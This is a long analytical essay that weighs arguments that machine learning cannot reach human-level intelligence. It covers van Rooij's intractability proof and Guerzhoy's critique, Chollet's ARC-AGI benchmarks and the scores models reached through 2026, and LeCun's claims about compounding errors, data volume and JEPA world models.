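Pearl thought that machines could reach human level with the right tools. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a much broader doubt in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors include specialists in computational complexity. The researchers accept that the mind may be a kind of computer, but say they have proved that recreating a mind by machine learning is intractable.

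Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person did in it, *b*. The examples come from a distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each pair. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that behaves like a person.

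The program does not have to be very humanlike. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviors and a person might show any of five of them in a given situation. A program that picks at random will do something humanlike 5 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia succeeds if her program does slightly better than that, and her method need not succeed every time. "Slightly better" means that the advantage over chance is at least 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed number *d* once *n*, the length of the description of a situation, is large enough.

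### How the proof works

The proof connects this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The player gets examples that each pair a string of *n* binary digits with a yes-or-no answer. Either some fast program of length *k* or less always gives the right answer, or no program of that length does better than chance by more than a minute amount, and the player has to say which. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a theorem by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, to show that the puzzle is NP-hard. That means a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers are quick to check.

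The argument then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to that method. Treat the strings as situations and the yes-or-no answers as behaviors, and set the length limit *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

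The learning method has to find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it cannot find one if no program beats chance. The tests are also quick enough. For strings of 10,000 digits, a program might need to be right only 50.01 percent of the time, and about a billion new examples would be enough to tell this from 50 percent. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, with only a small chance of error. Most computer scientists assume, without proof, that this is impossible. If they are right, no fast method solves AI-by-Learning.

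Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single general ability such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the abilities separately would not help, because either one of the parts or combining them would be intractable. They call existing systems "decoys" that look humanlike in casual tests but fail rigorous ones.

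### Whether the proof is about people

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof fails where it gives the learning method the examples from the puzzle. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that in the story about Dr. Ingenia, *D* is the distribution of human behavior, while in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate. A method might therefore learn human behavior well and be useless at the puzzle without contradicting anything.

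The proof therefore establishes that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, which computer scientists already believed. The conclusion about AI would require showing that no fast method can learn the particular distribution that people produce. Guerzhoy compares drawing that conclusion from the general result to calling one particular logic formula hard to solve because logic formulas in general are hard.

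He also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that computers can learn. None of its steps uses any fact about people, so one could replace human behavior with sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The same reasoning would then show that learning this task is intractable, though it is obviously easy. It would also show this for classifying the labeled photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks learned to do in the 2012 breakthrough in vision.

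Those networks succeeded because they suited the data. As Brooks noted, they recognize a cat in the same way wherever it appears, which suits photographs but not random dots. Such a preference is called an inductive bias. Human behavior also has structure: chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people nearly always write sentences that follow the grammar of some language. It is still an open question whether a practical learning method has the right biases for everything people do, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have answered it.

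Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound. They argue that real engineers face a task at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because she has perfect data and an easy target. That would follow if they had only made her task easier, but they also required her method to work on any distribution, which may be far harder than learning from people.

The proof could perhaps be repaired by finding some part of human behavior that is as hard as the puzzle. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, such as scrambling a message with a secret key, and no practical method could learn to predict the scrambled messages from examples alone. Guerzhoy replies that the task gets easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and that it is unnatural if the data leave out the key. Another person could not predict the messages either, so a machine that failed to would be no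 less humanlike.

Applying the theorem to existing systems also raises a problem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that these systems do not even meet Dr. Ingenia's low standard of beating chance slightly. But a language model may have 100,000 tokens to choose from. If 1,000 of them would be acceptable as the next token in a passage, a random choice would be acceptable 1 percent of the time, and current models do far better than that on text they have never seen. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that success in simple situations will not extend to complex ones, and that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike has not tested it critically enough. But the theorem does not establish how complex a situation must be before systems begin to fail, so it gives no reason to expect failure on any particular task. And if every impressive result is taken to show only that the test was too easy, it is hard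 to see what result would count against the claim.

Even a complete proof would show more about the limits of imitating people than about the limits of what computers can do. A chess program that beats every human player does not play like a person. Dr. Ingenia's examples show only what people do, but developers can train a chess program by rewarding wins. They can train language models on mathematics problems in a similar way, by checking the answers.

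Van Rooij and colleagues also draw a more modest conclusion, which does not depend on the theorem. They object to calling human-level AI inevitable, and say that anyone who does so would need to show that they have a practical way of building it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable.

### Children and evolution

If brains are computers, the theorem also applies to them. No child could learn every possible distribution from examples, yet children learn to talk from the speech around them. The natural explanation is that speech has a structure that suits the biases children are born with. If so, learning human behavior from examples is not always intractable, and a machine with suitable biases might be able to do it too.

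Evolution had to produce those biases. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that this is awkward for anyone who thinks both that people are purely physical and that no physical process could produce human-level language in a practical amount of time. They must believe either that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or that the usual assumption about hard problems is false. This argument is a little too quick, because evolution produced human beings only once, over billions of years and with an immense number of organisms. That shows that a physical process can produce a mind, but not that engineers can do so with limited time and resources.

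The 2024 paper does not answer the objection from evolution directly. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result would hold even if everything the human mind does were tractable, because the hard part is finding the right program, not running it. That leaves open how evolution found it. In 2020 van Rooij, Patricia Rich and two others argued that intractability is also a problem for evolutionary explanations of the mind, so nobody can assume evolution would find a good solution just because one exists. A defender of the proof could add that evolution did not have to match a target set in advance, whereas Dr. Ingenia does. But AI developers don't have to match one either, and most would be satisfied with a machine that does the work, whether or not it behaves like a person.

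### What each theorem takes for granted

Guerzhoy classifies Pearl's doubt and van Rooij's as the same kind of claim, that a neural network could represent the necessary knowledge but could not learn it from the available data. Each relies on a theorem that holds for the learner it describes, and the dispute is about whether real systems are learners of that kind. Minsky and Papert's result similarly depended on an assumption, that the network had a single layer of trainable weights.

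Pearl's argument assumes a learner that only observes and knows nothing about causes beforehand. This describes language models poorly, because they learn from reports of other people's experiments and can now run their own. Anyone can check this by looking at the training text and at what agents do. Van Rooij's argument assumes that a method able to learn human behavior would have to be able to learn almost anything. Nobody has shown this, and a proof would be very difficult because it would need an exact mathematical description of how people behave. Proving that human behavior is easy to learn would be just as difficult. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves that it is possible.

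## Chollet on learning new tasks

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, shared Pearl's and van Rooij's suspicion of systems that learn from large amounts of data. He offered about a thousand puzzles, rather than a theorem, and expected such systems to fail on them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been measuring how well programs did particular tasks and should instead measure how efficiently programs learned new ones.

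### Buying skill

Chollet thought skill at one task was weak evidence of intelligence because developers can increase it by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it more practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. In the extreme case, a table listing the right response to every situation would do a task perfectly and be useless for anything else.

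He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill at tasks it did not know beforehand. For a single task, his formula comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge about the task built into the system before it starts, whether by evolution or by a programmer. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. If the shortest program that handles the practice cases perfectly supplies 70 percent of what the shortest program for the whole task needs, the difficulty is 0.3. If the practice program already handles the whole task, the difficulty is zero, and even a perfect score is no sign of intelligence. If two systems reach the same skill but one needs ten times the priors and experience, it is a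 tenth as intelligent on that task. A system's overall intelligence is an average over many tasks.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every task, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a test should hold constant.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is just efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. A forecaster has a different reason for caution. If a company can afford enough data to get a machine to do a job, the machine will do it, however inefficiently it learned. Inefficient learning limits what machines can do only where data are scarce or the task keeps changing.

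### A puzzle with three examples

Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, consist of colored grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids (usually three), works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

In one of the puzzles, a red shape moves toward a blue one until they touch. A version of it might have three examples. In the first, the red shape starts above the blue one with a gap of four squares and moves down four. This fits both the right rule and "move down four squares". In the second, the red shape starts to the left with a gap of two squares and moves right two, which rules out "move down four squares". In the third, it starts below and moves up. The test grid has the red shape on the right with a gap of three squares. No example covered that direction, but most people will move the shape three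 squares left without hesitating.

People find this easy because they see two objects, one moving until it hits the other, while a computer receives hundreds of separate numbers. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about age four. It includes simple counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and can touch. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the hidden test puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

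Neural networks usually learn from many examples of the same task. On this test they would have about three for each puzzle, and the hidden puzzles followed rules that did not appear in the public ones. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test. But he thought other programs might succeed, particularly ones that search for a short program to fit the examples. He thought a program that matched people on the puzzles would be able to learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a handful of demonstrations.

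### Five years of low scores, then o3

For several years the results seemed to support Chollet. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fit, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models did worse, with GPT-3 solving none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 percent in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, partly by drawing so much research into language models.

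That month he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prize money. The best entries that year adjusted a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. One team scored 55.5 percent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the best entry with published code scored 53.5 percent.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent at an estimated cost of about $20 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, which would cost over $3,000 a puzzle at the same rate, it scored 87.5 percent. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, but not on the hidden ones. Chollet called the result "surprising and important" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier language models could not. He did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy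 puzzles. He has since credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Chollet's narrowest prediction, that making language models larger would not be enough, held up. The foundation reports that in March 2026 the latest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason before answering. But OpenAI trained a language model to write out long chains of reasoning, and scores rose from 5 percent to over 75 percent within a year, without a different kind of machine. The previous four years of failure were therefore a poor guide to how soon a model would succeed.

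### ARC-AGI-2 and the trouble with practice puzzles

Chollet was already working on a second version, and he predicted that o3 might score below 30 percent on it. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles had the same format but combined several rules, and they took people about five minutes each, compared with about 30 seconds for the originals. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle, but o3 scored only 3 percent.

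| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the annual contest | 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31%, at $0.81 a puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness from the company Poetiq | 54%, at $31 a puzzle |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
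| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the annual contest | 91.25% |

The 2025 contest and Gemini figures come from Chollet and colleagues, and the Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the 95.8 percent figure from ARC Prize. Chen's score is especially impressive because contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. His system won the first ARC-AGI grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

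Some of this skill may come from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's own color code. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, though they could not measure how much this raised its score. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles would be very different from the practice ones.

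Two small systems suggest how much practice can raise a score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC puzzles and solved about 76 percent of the public test set. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one processor. It solved only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. The other system, CompressARC, has no prior practice. It starts afresh on each puzzle, learns only from that puzzle's grids, and solves about 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1. By Chollet's definition, CompressARC could be the more intelligent of the two despite its lower score, but the leaderboard ranks them only by score and cost.

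### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet had already suggested that interactive tests might work better. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can use up to five keys, an undo key and a pointer. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to line up a bucket and pour paint to copy a small picture in the corner. The games use no words or numbers, and new levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

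Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, it is:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

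If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 percent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to do well by trying everything, although in official runs the foundation now stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

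A model can therefore succeed at many games and still score low. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July 2026, which Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took to mean it solved fewer than one game in ten. But a model that finished every level of every game would also score about 7.8 percent if it took 3.6 times as many actions as the human figure.

However, the earliest models did fail, with four leading ones scoring below 1 percent at the launch. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 percent, at a cost of about $10,000. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports the foundation's findings from 160 recorded games. By its sixth action in the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered that one key turned the bucket and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two facts. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for the arcade classic Breakout and wasted its moves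 playing it that way.

That spring Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The rise began within a few months:

| Date | Model | Official setup | With the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Four leading models | Under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
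| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and OpenAI itself measured the 38.3 percent.

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning moves, a step Opus 4.7 had missed with the bucket. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on this benchmark.

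That parity applies only to actions. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 for each game they tried. Astra had also read far more text in training than any person could. Chollet's definition divides by priors and experience, but the score does not adjust for this reading. Instead, the test relies on games so unfamiliar that earlier experience doesn't help much.

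Developers may have weakened that safeguard by having their models practice on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public, and has not explained why the model's score rose so much. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over the previous model than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than that model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. But ARC Prize attributed the rise on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ deliberately from the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games alone would not explain scores near 100 percent.

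### One model with two scores

Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent differ because of the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves from one move to the next. The other harness, called a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own settings. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game so that the model can keep using it.

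Constantin (2026) gives the skeptical reading in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at full effort without the adapter. Many news reports also compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though Sol had used the standard harness. A fair comparison would be 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, or 99.9 percent with the 38.3 percent that OpenAI got from Sol using similar settings.

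The foundation had warned about harnesses at the launch. Researchers at Duke University had built one around Claude Opus 4.6 while working on a few public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued at the time that a real AGI should not need people to prepare it for each task, because ordinary people can play the games without preparation.

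OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, contains nothing about the games, and it worked across all the hidden ones. A person who forgot every thought they had not written down would play worse too, and nobody would consider normal memory an unfair aid. Chollet made the same distinction between kinds of help in July, after OpenAI complained about Sol's score. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interpreted this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

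The higher score is a better measure of what a computer can do, because any practical system has a memory. The lower score is more useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and it suggests that Astra is still poor at choosing what to write down. Both are far above the scores of March 2026.

### Whether the goalposts moved

ARC Prize has replaced each test around the time machines mastered it, and it did not declare AGI when Astra reached 99.9 percent. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It uses each version of the test to look for abilities that machines still lack, so it treats a solved test as a sign that one of those gaps has closed.

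Chollet had said as much before the later versions came out, writing in December 2024 that AGI would have arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 percent on both earlier versions but 7.8 percent on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which is also good evidence that ARC-AGI-3 tests something different. The case is weaker for ARC-AGI-2, which was mostly a harder test of the same kind as the first. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation changed two of its scoring rules, both in the models' favor. At first a model got no credit for beating the human figure on a level, but by April it could earn a little extra, which could make up for slower play on other levels. The human figure also became easier to match. At the launch it came from the second-best of ten players, but by April it came from the middle one of those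 who finished the level. If five people finished in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 actions, a model that took 12 would have scored 69 percent against the old figure and 100 percent against the new one.

So the charge of moving goalposts is mostly unfair to Chollet, but his method limits what forecasters can infer from these scores. When designers choose tasks that people can do and current models cannot, the first scores will always be low, whether the obstacle is fundamental or minor. Reasoning models first passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1 five years after its release. They took less than a year and a half to do the same on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3.

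The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. That November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Whether this counts against their claim depends on what "paradigm-shifting" and "very efficiently" mean, which a test would at least settle in advance. But inventing new ideas is hard for most people too. If untrained people cannot do the new tasks, ARC-AGI-4 will no longer fit Chollet's rule for recognizing AGI, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be much fairer.

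## LeCun on predicting text

Yann LeCun has a lower opinion of large language models than Chollet does, and says they will never lead to human-level intelligence. In the late 1980s he developed the convolutional network, the type of neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. After 12 years at Meta, he left to start AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

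LeCun doubts the method of predicting text, but he expects other kinds of machine to succeed. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told James Manyika of Google that there was no question in his mind that machines would one day match people in every domain. He has a financial interest in doubting text prediction, since AMI Labs is building an alternative, but he already held this view at Meta, which was spending heavily on its own language models.

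### Compounding errors

Language models are autoregressive, which means that each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun argues that a wrong token therefore spoils what follows. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, wrote that this made autoregressive models "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix it. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

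| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000 | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even if the formula is right, it does not set a fixed limit on how long a reliable answer can be. Each time developers cut the error rate by a factor of ten, a model can write answers ten times as long with the same reliability.

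The formula also depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The error rate must be the same at every position, errors must be independent, and the model must never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

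The assumption about recovery matters most. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token, but a 10 percent chance of recovering at each token after that, it will be on track about 91 percent of the time in a long answer (0.1 ÷ 0.11). That share does not fall as the answer gets even longer. Miranda proposed testing which of the two patterns real systems follow, but did not report any results.

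Reasoning models do recover from mistakes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to around 10,000, and its score on a mathematics competition for high school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It had learned to recheck its steps and start again when something looked wrong. Under LeCun's formula, a model writing 10,000 tokens would score 71 percent only if it made about one fatal error in every 29,000 tokens.

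Results on long agent tasks give LeCun more support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often agents complete software tasks that take people different lengths of time. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is the exponential decline LeCun described, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones. But METR also found that the length of tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about an hour in early 2025, and agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

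Errors need not build up when software can check each step, because the model can discard a bad step and try again. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced ran to 17 million lines, all checked by computer, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The argument is a reasonable concern for long tasks that nobody can check along the way, but it does not show that the method is doomed. LeCun was still calling it doomed in September 2025, a year after the first reasoning model came out, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports.

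### A child's data and a model's

LeCun's second argument compares what a language model reads with what a small child sees. In the version that the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported in November 2026, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 115 trillion bytes

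A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 trillion bytes. Nearly all the public text on the internet, 30 trillion tokens, would be 90 trillion bytes. LeCun rounds both sides of his comparison to 100 trillion and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The multiplication is right, but LeCun's earlier figures gave the child a much larger advantage. In the 2024 slides, he put the optic nerves at 20 million bytes a second and the model's text at 20 trillion bytes, so the child had seen more than 50 times as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked the optic nerve figure that year and found an estimate about ten times lower, close to the one he uses now. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 million bytes a second, at which the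 child has seen slightly less than the 60 trillion bytes a model reads. He drew the same conclusion each time, even though the child's advantage has fallen from more than fiftyfold to about twofold, so the conclusion can't depend much on the size of that advantage.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a kitchen wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes by LeCun's count, about as many as 12,000 books contain. When Fridman objected that text is much more compressed than video, LeCun agreed but said the repetition in video is an advantage, because a network that learns by prediction needs patterns it can predict, and video has more of them. That may be true, but then the important difference is the kind of pattern, which a byte count does not measure.

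Children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl, Kelli, who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When they told her to look up, she kept her head still and reached upward. Her case does not show that text would be enough, because she could handle objects and move around, and LeCun thinks touch carries about as much data as vision.

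The claim about training on text alone no longer describes the leading models, which also learn from images and often from sound and video. In the 2024 interview LeCun called this cheating because, he said, the models use language as a crutch for poor vision. He didn't expect such training to give them even a cat's understanding of the world. This is a separate argument, which the comparison of bytes does not support.

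LeCun's argument would be stronger if he compared the words a child hears with the words used to train a model. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training models on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, or at least 150,000 times as many. Some of this gap comes from the training method. In the first contest, in 2023, the best network trained on 100 million words did about as well on grammar tests as Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, but it had learned far less about the world. Children also learn language with the help of what they see and hear. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one baby's head. Given a word, the network then picked the right picture out of four about 62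 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Current language models learn language much less efficiently than children do, though this matters mainly where data are scarce, as they are for robots.

### Predicting the gist of what happens next

LeCun's third argument is that language models cannot plan because they have no proper world model. A world model, in his sense, predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. In *Yann LeCun*, an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gives the example of driving beside a cliff. A person knows without trying it that turning the wheel toward the edge will send the car over, while a machine that learned only by trial and error would have to fall off thousands of times to learn this.

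LeCun accepts that a language model can plan a trip from New York to Paris in steps that words describe well, such as taking a taxi to the airport. He doesn't think it can break the plan down further into the muscle movements for standing up from a chair, which people learn from experience and seldom put into words.

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years training networks to predict video the way language models predict text, but the networks did not gain a good understanding of video. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera turns to show more of a room, a network might reasonably predict another wall, but it cannot predict the texture of the carpet.

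LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which leaves out the carpet. One version works like this:

1. Take a video and hide part of it, such as the second half.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, which is its representation. A second encoder, usually almost identical, does the same for the whole video.
3. Another network, the predictor, tries to work out the second list from the first. For a robot or a car, it also receives an action, such as turning the wheel 10 degrees to the right.
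4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to the second list. The encoders can drop details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter.
5. An extra rule prevents collapse. If the encoders produced the same list for every video, the prediction would always be perfect and the network would have learned nothing. One such rule penalizes the network unless its numbers vary from one video to the next.

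To plan, the machine tries out different series of actions in the predictor and chooses the one that should end closest to its goal. It can carry out the first action, look at the result and plan again. Engineers have planned rocket flights with models of this general kind since the 1960s, but they wrote the equations themselves, whereas a JEPA is supposed to learn them.

### Results from Meta and AMI Labs

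Meta released its most advanced version, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In laboratories it had not seen before, it moved a cup to a place shown in a photograph in 80 percent of attempts, and a box in 65 percent. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action. An earlier V-JEPA correctly told possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, 98 percent of the time, while systems that predicted pixels did little better than guessing. On a harder version of this test, most of the models Meta tried, including some of its own, scored close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

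These results show that the method can learn some physics by watching, and that a robot can use it. But they do not show that it works better than rival methods. In 2025, robots from Physical Intelligence tidied unfamiliar kitchens using a network first trained on text and images, the kind of training LeCun calls cheating.

The company's research has also included text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), the researchers asked whether separate networks for text and for images come to organize the world in the same way. On a standard set of 1,024 images with matching texts, they found the ten nearest neighbors of each image according to an image network, and the ten nearest neighbors of each text according to a text network. They then counted how many neighbors the two lists shared:

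| Text network | Parameters | Shared neighbors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on text from web images | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Next-token prediction on the same text | – | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5, a general language model | 72 billion | 1.54 |

The JEPA learned from pairs of texts about the same scene, so its training favored keeping information about the scene and discarding the wording. It needed only 21.6 million training examples to match what next-token prediction achieved with 900 million. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting the next token is inefficient, but weaker evidence that it cannot work, because language models' representations become more like those of image networks as the models get larger. The paper also doesn't test planning, and its theory doesn't cover predictors that take actions into account, which a JEPA would need to plan.

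### Maps inside language models

Other researchers have looked for world models inside networks that predict tokens. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained such a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read what was on each square from the network's internal numbers with about 98 percent accuracy. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the network chose moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it was using its representation of the board to choose them.

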